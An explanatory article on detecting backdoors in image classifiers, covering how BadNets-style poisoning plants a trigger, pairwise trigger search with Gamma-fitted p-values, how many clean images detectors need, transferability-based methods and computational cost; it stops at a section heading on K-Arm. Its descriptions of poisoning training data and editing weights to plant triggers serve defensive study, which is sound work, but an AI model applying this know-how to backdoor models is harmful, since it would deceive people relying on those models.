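# How much clean data backdoor defences need, and how to inspect a model with little or none

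## Backdoors, and what a defender uses clean data for

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a trained machine-learning model. It appears only when an input contains a trigger, a pattern that the attacker chose. Researchers have studied backdoors mostly in image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as types of traffic sign. A backdoored classifier is about as accurate on ordinary pictures as one without a backdoor, but it assigns a picture that contains the trigger to the class the attacker wanted.

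Ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal a backdoor, because only the attacker knows what trigger to put in the test pictures. Most defences still rely on clean pictures, meaning pictures without a trigger, but they use them to search for a backdoor rather than to measure accuracy. The number of clean pictures this search needs matters a great deal, because many people who run a classifier have only a few and some have none.

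### How an attacker plants a backdoor

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg gave the standard example. They started with 8,612 images of US traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some of the stop-sign images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, and changed the copies' labels from "stop" to "speed limit". Then they trained a network on the originals and the altered copies together. Training rewards a network for matching the labels it receives, so the network learned to treat the yellow square as a reason to answer "speed limit".

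The finished network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor. Gu and his co-authors then stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A buyer who checks only clean accuracy would accept this network. The average hides a drop in accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but the buyer has no backdoor-free version of the model to compare it with. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, none of 90 different backdoors raised the error on clean images by more than 0.17 percentage points.

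Retraining for a new task does not reliably remove the backdoor either. When Gu and colleagues used clean Swedish images to adapt a backdoored US network to Swedish signs, the retrained network was 74.9% accurate on clean signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. An attacker can also add a backdoor without poisoning any training data, by altering the weights (the numbers set during training) of a finished model.

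### Source and target classes

In the stop-sign example, the source class (the input's true class) is "stop", and the target class (the class the trigger makes the model predict) is "speed limit". A universal backdoor works on inputs from every class except the target. A source-specific backdoor works only on inputs from one or a few source classes.

A backdoor meant to be source-specific can end up working on every class. If every training image with a yellow square is labelled "speed limit", the network may learn to give that label to any sign with a yellow square. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how a US intelligence research programme prevented this when it built thousands of backdoored models for testing detectors. The builders also pasted the trigger onto images from other classes and kept the correct labels,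 so the network had to learn the combination of trigger and source class.

Which clean images are useful depends on the type of backdoor. The right trigger pattern will activate a universal backdoor on almost any image the defender has. If the backdoor works only on stop signs, a thousand pictures of warning signs will not activate it, even if the defender has guessed the trigger exactly.

### Two ways to write a trigger down

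To search for a trigger, a defender needs a formula for how a trigger changes an image. Two formulas are standard, and in both, x is the clean image as an array of pixel values and x′ is the image with the trigger.

The additive form is

x′ = clip(x + v)

where v is a perturbation of the same size as the image, and clipping forces each result back into the valid range, for instance 0 to 255. If a pixel has the value 200 and v adds 80, the result is 255. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, use this form for triggers that people cannot see: a faint change spread over the whole image, or a modest change to a handful of pixels. The size of the trigger is a norm of v, such as the sum of its absolute values.

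The mask-and-pattern form is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·p

where p is a pattern of colours and m is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel position. Where m is 1 the pattern replaces the image, where m is 0 the image stays as it was, and values in between blend the two. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, an early detector that most later ones take as their baseline, search for triggers of this kind. The size of the trigger is the sum of the mask values, so an opaque square of 4 by 4 pixels has size 16.

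A sticker fits the mask form naturally. The additive form can imitate a pure white sticker, because adding 255 across the sticker's area and clipping gives white on any background. It cannot produce a mid-grey sticker, because the amount to add would depend on the background. Some triggers fit neither formula well. The TrojAI programme also used Instagram-style photo filters, which shift the colours of the whole picture in a way that depends on its content. Reese and his co-authors report that these filters were hard to detect with methods built to look for a compact patch.

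### The defender has the model but not its training set

The altered stop signs are in the training set, but the defender often cannot inspect it. In the post-training setting, the defender receives a finished model without access to its training data and must decide whether to trust it. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that nearly 60% work in this setting.

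A defender may lack the training data for ordinary reasons. A company may have outsourced the training, or the data may be medical or customer records that the supplier cannot lawfully share. Xiang and colleagues give the examples of a classifier in a phone app, whose users never see the data, and one in a legacy system whose training data has been lost. Many people also download models that someone else trained.

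In August 2025, only 7.1% of the 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, named a training dataset in the metadata field meant for it (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*). That figure understates disclosure, since some developers describe their data elsewhere and many of the models have hardly any users. Models with disclosed, available training data made up a larger share of downloads, but that share fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025 (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025, *Economies of Open Intelligence*). Even a named dataset may not help much, because an attacker who poisoned a private copy can truthfully name the clean public original.

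The defender usually does have a clean set, meaning trigger-free examples from the same kind of source as the training data but separate from it. Xiang and his co-authors give the example of two dog-breed databases, where the developer trained on one and the defender owns the other. Abad and her co-authors call a clean holdout set a standard assumption in the field, but they object to the many methods that require clean examples from the training set itself, which someone who downloads a model is unlikely to have.

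Having the training set does not remove the need for clean examples. *SCR* (2026) addresses a defender who has all the training data, controls training and wants to pick out the poisoned images, but it still assumes the defender also has a small labelled set known to be clean.

### Four jobs for clean images

Papers tend to state a single number for the clean data they use, though that data can serve up to four different purposes. A method that needs no clean data for one purpose may still need it for another.

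The first use of clean images is to fit a candidate trigger. The defender picks a suspected target class, starts from a blank pattern, applies it to clean images, and adjusts it step by step until the model assigns most of them to that class. Xiang and his co-authors stop when the share reaches a chosen level such as 80%. Defenders search this way because a backdoored model contains a shortcut, so a small pattern is enough for the attacked class, while an unattacked class needs a large one. This difference holds only for a pattern that works on many images at once, because a small change tailored to a single image can usually change the predicted class even in a model with no backdoor.

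The defender then tests the candidate pattern on the same images or, preferably, a fresh batch, and measures the misclassification fraction, which is the fraction of clean images that the pattern sends to the target class. With twenty images this fraction moves in steps of 5%, and with one image it is either 0 or 1. The defender also needs the fraction with no pattern applied, because a model may confuse similar classes even without a backdoor. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI and that many of them turned out to be ordinary classification errors.

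To set the alarm threshold, the defender needs to know what pattern sizes to expect in a clean model, which is the null distribution of the statistic. Without it, a pattern of size 16 means little. Xiang and his co-authors estimate this distribution from the suspect model itself. They fit a pattern for every pair of source and target classes, treat most of the results as normal, and calculate how improbable the most extreme one is. Raising an alarm when that probability is below 0.05 should wrongly flag about 5% of clean models. This step needs no additional images, but the pattern sizes were estimated from clean images, and if there were too few, the sizes will be noisy and a true outlier will be harder to see.

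The defender's last job is to repair the model. Xiang et al. would rather discard a backdoored model and get another from a more trustworthy source, but a replacement may not exist. If there is none, the defender can fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on clean images with the estimated trigger added and the correct labels kept, so that it unlearns the backdoor. Experimenters usually allow a clean set 5% the size of the training data for repair. The defender has to keep some of the clean images out of the fine-tuning to check how it affected ordinary accuracy. Reese et al. think that repair always lowers accuracy somewhat, and that repairing a model with no backdoor does so without any benefit.

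### A ladder of access

Defenders differ widely in what they hold. The table sets out five levels of access, with the effect of each on the four jobs.

| What the defender holds | What follows |
|---|---|
| Many labelled images per class | All four jobs are possible, for each source class separately |
| A few labelled images per class | Fitting still works, but a pattern may suit those particular images, and the misclassification fraction is coarse |
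| One labelled image per class | No meaningful fraction for a single source class; images from different classes have to serve together |
| Unlabelled or out-of-domain images | The model's own predictions have to stand in for labels; an out-of-domain image has no true class at all |
| No images | The defender must generate inputs or examine the model's weights and internal responses, and cannot check a repair on real examples |

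TrojAI's contests, run by the US standards institute NIST, give an idea of the upper end of how much clean data a defender might have. In the first round, *image-classification-jun2020*, each model came with 100 clean images for each of its five classes. The second round, *image-classification-aug2020*, provided only 10 or 20 images per class and used models with 5 to 25 classes. It also varied the backdoors, which could attack one class, two classes or all of them. In both rounds the images came from the same distribution as the training data but were not part of it. Someone who has downloaded a model may not have such images.

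This ranking of data is only rough. A thousand unlabelled pictures of traffic signs are more useful to a defender than one labelled picture of each sign, because the model can sort them into classes. Xiang and colleagues note that if the classifier rarely errs on a class, the images it assigns to that class are a good substitute for labelled ones. A traffic-sign classifier will also assign pictures of cats and furniture to classes, but a defender learns little from those assignments about how the model treats real signs.

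A "data-free" method uses no real examples, clean or poisoned. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) adopts a strict version, with no substitute data either. Its defender knows the network's architecture and can send inputs to the head, the final part that turns internal features into class scores, and read the scores. The defender needs little else, but must have a copy of the model whose head can be run separately. A customer who can only submit pictures to a remote service could not use the method.

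Reference models are models that the defender knows to be clean or backdoored and uses to set a detector's threshold or to train the detector. They are a different kind of resource and do not belong on the ladder. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) lists methods that train a classifier on such models to tell the two kinds apart. TrojAI gave its contestants many reference models, including 1,000 in the first round, about half of which had backdoors. Reese and his co-authors report that detectors based on a model's weights did best on smaller models when reference models were available.

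Outside a contest, someone has to build the collection of models. Xiang and his co-authors thought it unrealistic to expect a defender to have one, and Abad and colleagues point to the resources required, since the models often have to be trained from scratch. Training them also takes data, so a detector that needs no images during the inspection may have needed a great many beforehand. Two methods labelled "data-free" can therefore differ greatly in what the user must supply.

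## Estimating a trigger for each class pair, and why it takes many images

A defender does not know which source and target classes the attacker chose, so the detector of Xiang and colleagues tries every ordered pair. For each pair, such as "automobile" to "truck", it searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the model classify most clean images of the source class as the target class. "Truck" to "automobile" requires a separate search, so a model with K classes needs K(K − 1) searches, or 90 for ten classes.

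In pairwise estimation, each search uses images from only one source class. This lets the defender find a backdoor that works on a single class, but it also requires a separate set of images for every class.

### The search for one pair

Take a source class s and a target class t, and suppose the defender holds N clean images of class s. The ideal search would solve this problem:

minimise d(v) subject to (1/N) Σ 1[f(clip(x + v)) = t] ≥ π

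Here v is the perturbation and d(v) is its size. Xiang and his co-authors mostly use the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. f(·) is the class the model predicts, and 1[…] is 1 when the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over the N images, so the left side of the constraint is the misclassification fraction. The defender chooses π, the fraction to reach, and the authors set it to 0.8.

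Gradient methods cannot solve this problem as it stands. They work out how a tiny change to each pixel would change the quantity of interest, and a tiny change usually leaves a count of misclassified images exactly where it was. The authors therefore replace the count with a smooth substitute, or surrogate:

J(v) = −(1/N) Σ p(t | clip(x + v))

where p(t | ·) is the probability that the model gives to class t. Lowering J raises the average probability of the target class. The search then runs as follows:

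1. Start with v = 0 and measure the fraction of source images that the model already assigns to t.
2. If the fraction is at least π, stop.
3. Otherwise, change v by a small step in the direction that lowers J fastest.
4. Measure the fraction again and go back to step 2.

J has no penalty on the size of v. The pattern stays small because it starts at zero and stops growing as soon as it works. It may not be the smallest possible pattern, but detection only requires the attacked pair's pattern to be much smaller than the others. An explicit size penalty would add another setting for the defender to tune. Step length does matter, because a long step can overshoot and leave the pattern larger than necessary, while very short steps make the search slow.

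The exact choice of surrogate makes little difference. J still includes images that have already changed class, so the paper also tests one version that drops them and another that uses only images the model classified correctly to begin with. At the usual alarm threshold, the results of the three versions never differed by more than one classifier in a group of 25.

### From ninety sizes to one probability

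The searches give K(K − 1) pattern sizes, and the detector takes the reciprocal of each, r = 1/d(v). An unusually small pattern then has an unusually large r, so it falls in the right tail of the distribution instead of being crowded near zero.

Xiang and his co-authors model the null distribution, the spread of r without a backdoor, as a Gamma distribution, which covers positive numbers and has a long right tail. They fit it to the suspect model's own values, some of which may come from a backdoor. They assume that an attack has only one target class, so at most K − 1 pairs can be involved. They therefore set aside the K − 1 largest values and use the remaining (K − 1)² for the fit. With ten classes, they set aside nine values and use 81.

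In a clean model, though, the nine largest values are ordinary ones that happen to be large. If the defender treated the other 81 as a complete sample, the fitted curve would fall away too early and ordinary large values would look suspicious. The defender therefore treats the 81 values as a truncated sample, and chooses the Gamma curve that makes them most probable given that they all lie below r_min, the smallest of the nine values set aside. Each value r contributes g(r)/G(r_min), where g(r) is the height of the curve at r and G(r_min) is the probability of a draw below r_min. The fitted curve covers the whole range, including the part above r_min.

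The last step is a p-value for the largest value, r_max:

p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K(K−1))

G(r_max) is the probability that one draw from the null distribution falls below r_max. If the pairs' values are independent, G(r_max) raised to the power K(K − 1) is the probability that all of them fall below r_max. So p is the chance that a clean model would produce at least one value this large. If p is below 0.05, the detector raises an alarm and reports the pair that produced r_max, with that pair's pattern as an estimate of the trigger.

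The exponent accounts for the number of pairs tested. With 90 pairs, a value that a single draw would exceed once in 1,000 times gives p = 0.086, which is not enough for an alarm. A traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes has 1,806 pairs, so the largest value raises an alarm only if a single draw would exceed it less than once in about 35,000 times. Estimating such a small probability depends heavily on the Gamma curve having the right shape in its tail. A two-class model has only two pairs, and after the defender sets one aside, the single remaining value is not enough to fit a distribution.

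In another paper, *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Xiang, Miller and Kesidis choose which values to set aside by target class instead of by size. They treat each class in turn as the suspected target, set aside the K − 1 pairs that lead to it, fit the Gamma curve to the rest, and calculate how improbable the largest set-aside value is. This gives one p-value per class, and the true target's should be abnormally small. They designed this version for a defender who has the training set, but the test uses only the pattern sizes.

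### Classes that the model already confuses

Some pairs need only a small pattern because the model already confuses the two classes. If a clean model labels 10% of cat pictures "dog", the search only has to make it label another 70% of the pictures "dog" to reach 80%. The search therefore stops early with a small pattern, which may be mistaken for a backdoor trigger.

Xiang and his co-authors correct for this with the search's own history. At every step, the search records the size of the pattern and the misclassification fraction. In the example, a graph of fraction against size starts at 10% when the size is zero. The authors fit a cubic curve that has to pass through the origin, and they let the recorded points slide to the right until the curve fits them best. The distance the points slide, d₀, is an estimate of how large a perturbation would have been needed to cause the original 10%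 confusion. They add it to the measured size, so that

r = 1/(d(v) + d₀)

and they make no correction for pairs with no initial confusion.

We can't tell from their experiments whether the correction prevents false alarms, because the detector raised none on their 25 clean classifiers even without it. With a stricter alarm threshold of 0.01, the correction increased the share of backdoored classifiers caught in one group from 84% to 96%, probably because it enlarges the patterns of confusable pairs, which leaves the attacked pair further from the rest.

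The correction also depends on an accurate estimate of the initial confusion, which takes many images. If a model mislabels 3% of one class as another, a defender with ten images of the first class has a 74% chance of seeing no confusion. With 100 images, the chance is about 5%.

Two classes can also be very similar even though the model rarely confuses them. A small change to the images may then make the model assign most of one class to the other, although the initial confusion is zero and the correction has no effect. Xiang and his co-authors acknowledge this problem and leave it for later work.

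### Why a few images are not enough

The test depends on unattacked pairs needing large patterns, which they do only when each pattern has to work on many images. The same authors note in their paper on reverse engineering that, without a backdoor, the smallest shared perturbation grows with the number of images whose classification it must change. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) explain in *L-RED* that with too few images per class, the patterns for unattacked pairs may be small too, in which case the attacked pair is no longer an outlier.

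A toy model, much simpler than any real network, shows how this can happen. Suppose that each of N source images lies a distance of 0.1 from the target class, and that each has to move in its own direction, perpendicular to the directions of all the others. A single perturbation v that moves every image must then reach at least 0.1 along each of the N directions. The smallest such v reaches exactly 0.1 along each, and by Pythagoras its norm is

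‖v‖ = √(0.1² + 0.1² + … + 0.1²) = 0.1 × √N

If the attacker has planted a trigger of norm 0.6 that moves every image of the source class into the target class, the defender never needs a perturbation larger than 0.6 for that pair, however many images there are.

| Images of the source class | Smallest pattern, unattacked pair | Smallest pattern, backdoored pair |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
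| 10 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 400 | 2.00 | 0.60 |

With up to 36 images, the two pairs look identical. The smallest change that moves so few images pushes each one separately, so the search doesn't need to use the backdoor. The defender therefore misses the attack, and the pattern the search returns is unrelated to the trigger. Beyond 36 images, the trigger is the smaller change, and the difference between the pairs grows to a factor of 1.7 at 100 images.

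Fainter triggers are easier to find in this model. A trigger of norm 0.2 would begin to stand out with more than four images, because moving that many separately, without the backdoor, would take a perturbation of norm greater than 0.2.

### Where real networks depart from the toy model

In a real network, the directions are not perpendicular. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each of many images, they computed the smallest perturbation that would change the predicted class. The directions of these perturbations overlapped heavily, and most of them lay close to a space with far fewer dimensions than the images have. A random perturbation drawn from the 100 most important directions changed the predicted class of nearly 38% of new images, while one of the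 same size drawn from all possible directions changed the class of only 10%.

Even a slight overlap changes the toy model a good deal. If every two directions have a cosine of c instead of zero, the smallest shared perturbation becomes

‖v‖ = 0.1 × √(N / (1 + (N − 1)c))

With c = 0.01, it is 0.71 at 100 images instead of 1.00, and 0.90 at 400 images instead of 2.00. It never exceeds 1.00. Each additional image widens the gap between attacked and unattacked pairs by less than the one before, so a defender can expect extra images to eventually make little difference.

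The overlap also means that a pattern fitted to a few images can work on many others in a model with no backdoor. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fitted one perturbation to 500 images, fewer than one per class, and it changed the predicted class of more than 30% of images outside that set. They counted any change of class, which is easier than a change to one chosen class. Still, a pattern that works on fresh images does not prove that a model has a backdoor, so a defender also has to check that the pattern is unusually small.

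The backdoored pair also differs from the toy model, in a way that helps the defender. In the toy model, that pair needs a pattern with the full norm of the trigger, but in a real network a weakened version of the trigger is often enough. Xiang and colleagues trained 25 classifiers with a trigger of norm 1.2, and the patterns they recovered had an average norm of only 0.10. Unattacked pairs needed 1.24 on average, so the detector could hardly have distinguished the backdoored pairs if they had needed the full trigger, but it caught all 25. Because the backdoored pair can need such a small pattern, it can stand out from the other pairs with far fewer images than the toy model's 36.

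### Tests on CIFAR-10

Xiang and his co-authors tested the detector on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes. They trained four groups of 25 classifiers:

- One group had a trigger that changed four pixels, with a norm of 0.6, and a single source class, "automobile".
- Another had the same source class and a faint chessboard pattern over the whole picture, with a norm of 0.2, which people cannot see.
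- A third used the chessboard with all nine other classes as sources.
- The last group was clean.

The attacker added 900 or 1,000 altered pictures to the 50,000 training pictures. The attack success rate is the share of pictures with the trigger that the classifier assigned to the target class. It averaged between 97% and 99% in the three attacked groups. Accuracy on clean pictures was about 91% in all four groups.

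The defender had 100 clean images per class, set π to 0.8 and used an alarm threshold of 0.05. An attacked classifier counted as detected only if the detector also identified a correct pair of source and target classes. For clean classifiers, the table gives the share that the detector correctly judged to be clean.

| Group of 25 classifiers | Standard version | With the confusion correction | Size measured by L1 norm | Null fitted to all 90 values |
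|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four pixels, one source class | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Chessboard, one source class | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| Chessboard, nine source classes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Clean | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The L1 norm in the table is the sum of the absolute pixel changes. The authors ran Neural Cleanse on the same classifiers, and it did well only against the backdoor with nine source classes.

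In the chessboard group with one source class, the detector found the right target class in all 25 cases, and its only errors were naming the wrong source class. These errors arose because a backdoor planted for one source class often worked on others too, which the authors call collateral damage. Whenever the detector named a wrong source class, the trigger moved more than 88% of that class's pictures to the target class, so for practical purposes the class was open to the attack.

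Collateral damage also helps to explain the right-hand column, where the authors fitted the Gamma curve to all 90 values instead of the 81 smallest, and detection fell to between 0.44 and 0.52. A backdoor with nine source classes produces up to nine very large values, and a backdoor with one source class can produce several through collateral damage. Including these values in the fit stretches the curve's tail until the largest value no longer looks improbable. Clean classifiers have no such values, so they still passed.

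The results depended much less on π. The detector caught at least 80% of the four-pixel backdoors whenever the authors set π between 0.4 and 0.9. In one classifier whose searches they plotted, the attacked pair was separate from the other 89 over a wide range of π. A defender should still avoid setting π above the share of images that the trigger itself can move, since the search would then have to find another way to move the rest.

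The results are strong, but 25 classifiers are not many. A detector with a true false positive rate of 11% would still have about a 5% chance of passing 25 clean models in a row. All the single-source attacks also used the same source class.

### How detection changes with the number of images

To find out how many images the detector needs, Xiang and his co-authors repeated the test on the four-pixel group with 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 clean images per class. The detection rate rose with the number of images, passing 80% at ten per class and levelling off beyond about 25 per class, or 250 images in total. They consider this a small requirement because the classifiers' training set had 5,000 images per class.

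The levelling off is to be expected if the images' directions overlap, as they do in the networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors examined. The early success is harder to reconcile with the toy model, in which a trigger of norm 0.6 stays hidden with up to 36 images. But the toy model assumes that the defender has to use the whole trigger, and one pattern recovered from this group was concentrated around just one of the four altered pixels.

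The sweep covered only backdoored classifiers, so a defender with ten images per class cannot tell from it how far to trust an alarm. With fewer images, the patterns of unattacked pairs become smaller and vary more from pair to pair, which could cause false alarms in clean models as well as hide real backdoors. The 80% figure may not hold for other models, since the same authors later detected only 29 of 60 backdoored classifiers of a different architecture using eight images per class.

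### Later tests of the same detector

Later tests produced many more false alarms, even with plenty of images. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), two of whom helped create the original detector, ran it on CIFAR-10 with 100 images per class. They tested ten clean models five times each, and the detector raised a false alarm in 38% of the runs, compared with none in the original experiments. The newer models used ResNet-18 instead of ResNet-20 and were trained differently, so a false positive rate measured on one kind of model may not hold for another.

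In *UMD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) found the same problem on three image datasets. The detector wrongly flagged 30% of clean CIFAR-10 models, 20% of clean models trained on ten ImageNet classes, and 80% of clean models trained on German traffic signs. The traffic-sign models had 43 classes and so 1,806 ordered class pairs, any of which could have an unusually small pattern without an attack. Researchers call such a pair an intrinsic or natural backdoor, because a small perturbation moves most images of one class to another even though nobody planted a backdoor.

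In tests by Yang and colleagues, detection varied widely with the type of trigger. The attacker poisoned as few training images as possible while keeping the backdoor effective. For universal backdoors, the detector caught every chessboard and single-pixel trigger, which are additive, but none of the opaque 3-by-3-pixel patches, which do not fit the additive formula.

For such triggers, the original paper has a version that searches for a perturbation of the network's internal features instead of the pixels. On the three attacked CIFAR-10 groups, it caught 88%, 100% and 100%, again with no false alarms. More images would not have helped the pixel version find a patch, because the problem is its formula for the trigger.

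Yang and colleagues also offer an answer to the problem of similar classes, which the confusion correction cannot solve. An unattacked pair can have a small pattern because the pattern adds features that really belong to the target class, such as a dog's ears to a cat. A planted trigger mostly works through other features. So they add a penalty to the search:

J(v) = Σ L(f(x + v), t) + λ Σ C(x + v)

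L is the usual training loss, which is low when the model assigns the altered image to class t. C measures how closely the network's internal features for the altered image resemble those of genuine images of class t, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the model has no backdoor, the search now has to find a larger pattern, because the penalty discourages patterns that work by producing the real features of class t.

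With this change, detection of the patch triggers rose from 0% to 54%, but the method still flagged 28% of clean CIFAR-10 models, down from 38%. The penalty also requires clean images of the target class, whereas the original search for a pair used only images of the source class.

### When fewer images work better

The number of images a defender needs also depends on what the defender measures. *UMD* still searches pair by pair but no longer relies on pattern size alone. It applies the pattern fitted for one pair to the source images of another and measures transferability, the fraction of images whose predicted class changes to the second pair's target class. Pairs that belong to the same attack share a trigger, so a pattern fitted for one should work for the others, while a pattern fitted for a natural backdoor between two classes usually should not. *UMD* selects a group of pairs whose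 patterns transfer well among themselves, and only then checks whether those patterns are unusually small.

It correctly passed 80% to 90% of clean models on the same three sets of images. On CIFAR-10, the test of pattern size without transferability wrongly flagged all ten clean models.

This method uses ten images per class for additive triggers, and it did even better with fewer, as long as there was more than one. A pattern fitted to many images of a class picks up general features of the target class, and those features transfer between unattacked pairs too. With few images, the pattern for an unattacked pair suits only those images. This is harmful when the defender compares pattern sizes but useful when the defender looks for patterns that transfer. The paper suggests starting with about 15 images per class and halving the number as long as implausibly many pairs appear to share a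 trigger.

Transferability can also be measured between single images. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (2022) does this for models with only two classes, where the pairwise method has too few values for a null distribution. It compares a transferability statistic with a fixed threshold of one half. In tests on 45 attacked and 45 clean models, the method caught about 80% of the attacks using two images per class, with false alarms on fewer than 10% of the clean models. Five images per class gave better results. With so few images the estimate is noisy, and a model can fall on the wrong side of the threshold by chance.

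A defender who wants the trigger itself, for instance to repair the model, may need many more pictures. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) reconstructs triggers in adapted versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, using pictures from outside the model's task. With 100 pictures in total, the reconstructed trigger sent an average of 60% of images to the backdoor's target class, rising to 89% with 500 pictures and 95% with 1,000. Results varied widely between tasks. For ImageNet, 100 pictures were enough for a success rate of 100%, but for UCF101, a set of human actions, the rate was 1% with 100 pictures, 53% with 500 and 84% with 1,000.

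## What it costs to test every class pair, and how to cut the search

Using more images makes a search more reliable but also slower, because every step processes all of them. The number of classes affects the total time even more, because it determines how many searches the defender has to run. Testing every pair takes minutes on a graphics processor (GPU) for a model with ten classes, but it can take weeks for a model with a thousand.

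### Counting the work

Most of the time goes into back-propagation, the calculation that works backwards through a network to find how each pixel affects the output. Xiang and colleagues worked out how many of these calculations pairwise estimation needs. With N clean images per class, each step of a search takes 2N back-propagations. If a search runs for T steps, and a model with K classes needs K(K − 1) searches, the total is

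2N · T · K(K − 1) = 2NTK(K − 1)

The factor of 2 probably arises because each step uses every image twice, once to compute the gradient and once to remeasure the misclassification fraction. The factor doesn't affect comparisons between methods.

The table gives the total for N = 25, the number of images per class beyond which detection levelled off in their CIFAR-10 tests.

| Classes (K) | Clean images | Class pairs | Back-propagations | Relative to ten classes |
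|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 250 | 90 | 4,500 T | 1 |
| 43 | 1,075 | 1,806 | 90,300 T | 20 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 9,900 | 495,000 T | 110 |
| 1,000 | 25,000 | 999,000 | 49,950,000 T | 11,100 |

The number of images grows in proportion to the number of classes, but the work grows roughly with the square of the number of classes. If each search takes 100 steps, a model with 1,000 classes needs about five billion back-propagations. Faster hardware, or several GPUs in parallel, would divide the time by a constant without changing how it grows.

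### Pooling saves nothing by itself

Pooled estimation, the approach of Neural Cleanse, runs one search per target class on images from all the other classes together. With ten classes that means 10 searches instead of 90, which looks like a large saving. But each pooled search uses (K − 1)N images instead of N, so the total is

2(K − 1)N · T · K = 2NTK(K − 1)

which is the same as before. With 25 images per class, the defender runs either 90 searches on 25 images each or 10 searches on 225 images each.

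In practice the pooled search can be slower, because a pattern that works on nine classes is harder to find than one that works on a single class, which makes T larger. Xiang and his co-authors timed both methods on their four-pixel backdoors, using 100 images per class and a Tesla M60 GPU. Their own detector averaged 698 seconds per model, and Neural Cleanse averaged 912.

Pooling saves work if it lets the defender use fewer images per class. With 1,000 classes and one image of each, every pooled search still uses 999 images, but the total falls from about 50 million T to 2 million T. If the defender uses M images per search regardless of the number of classes, the total is 2MTK, which grows only in proportion to K. For 1,000 classes and M = 250, the total is 500,000 T, a hundredth of the pairwise figure.

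This also explains why Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe the cost differently. In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, they call the cost of Neural Cleanse linear in the number of classes for universal backdoors and quadratic for source-specific ones. They are counting searches, which is a fair measure of the work only if every search processes the same number of images. *CLIP-Inspector* meets that condition because it makes one pass over the same 1,000 images for each candidate class, in 32 steps.

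### Running times on real hardware

The published times come from different machines and networks, so they give only a rough idea of how long testing takes. The times for the two face-recognition models are from Wang and colleagues, and those for ImageNet are from Shen and colleagues.

| Neural Cleanse on | Classes | Searches | GPU and year | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small face-recognition network | 1,283 | One per class | Titan X, 2019 | 5.2 hours |
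| A larger face-recognition network | 2,622 | One per class | Titan X, 2019 | Up to 17 days |
| ImageNet networks | 1,000 | One per class | Quadro RTX 6000, 2021 | 61 hours |
| An ImageNet network | 1,000 | One per pair | Quadro RTX 6000, 2021 | About two weeks |

The first row works out to 14.6 seconds per class, and the second to up to 560 seconds. The larger network has 16 layers instead of 8, and its input images have about 19 times as many pixels, so each back-propagation takes far more computation.

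The two-week figure is probably too low for a complete scan. It would allow 1.2 seconds for each of the 999,000 pairs, but the same machine needed about 220 seconds for each class in the row above. Shen and his co-authors give no accuracy for this test because Neural Cleanse could not finish it. They also found that it could not test every pair in a 23-class TrojAI model in 15 hours.

Long running times are a problem for researchers as well as users. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* describes methods that fit a pattern for every class as highly time-consuming, and it has a reduced benchmark of 1,410 models alongside its full benchmark of 4,702.

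### Stopping early with a shortlist

Wang and his co-authors noticed that a search finds a rough version of its pattern within the first few steps, and that most later steps only refine it. They therefore stop all the searches early and finish only the promising ones. On the network with 1,283 classes, the procedure was:

1. Advance the search for every class by one step, and list the 100 classes with the smallest patterns.
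2. Repeat until consecutive lists have had more than 50 classes in common for ten steps in a row.
3. Finish the searches for the 100 classes on the last list.
4. Finish the searches for another 100 classes chosen at random.

The random classes show how large an ordinary pattern is. Without them, the defender could only compare the suspicious classes with one another.

The first two steps took 35 minutes and the last two took 44, so the scan took 1.3 hours instead of 5.2. It found the attacked class, which stood out from the others as clearly as in the full scan. It also wrongly flagged nine other classes, compared with 23 in the full scan. The early steps must cover every class, so the time still grows with the number of classes.

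A fixed shortlist works only if the target class's pattern is already among the smallest when the shortlist is chosen. Shen et al. describe a 14-class TrojAI model with a universal backdoor in which the true target's pattern was still larger than most of the others after ten steps, so a shortlist of five classes left the target out.

To see how common this is, they tracked the searches on 100 backdoored models from each of the first four TrojAI rounds. After a short warm-up, the true target had the smallest pattern in only 60% to 70% of the models. The share rose to about 90% with further work on the promising classes. A longer warm-up for every class would take a lot of computation, and the number of steps needed varied between rounds. These figures somewhat overstate the risk of dropping the true target, because a shortlist keeps several classes and the target doesn't have to rank first.

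### Choosing the next search with K-Arm

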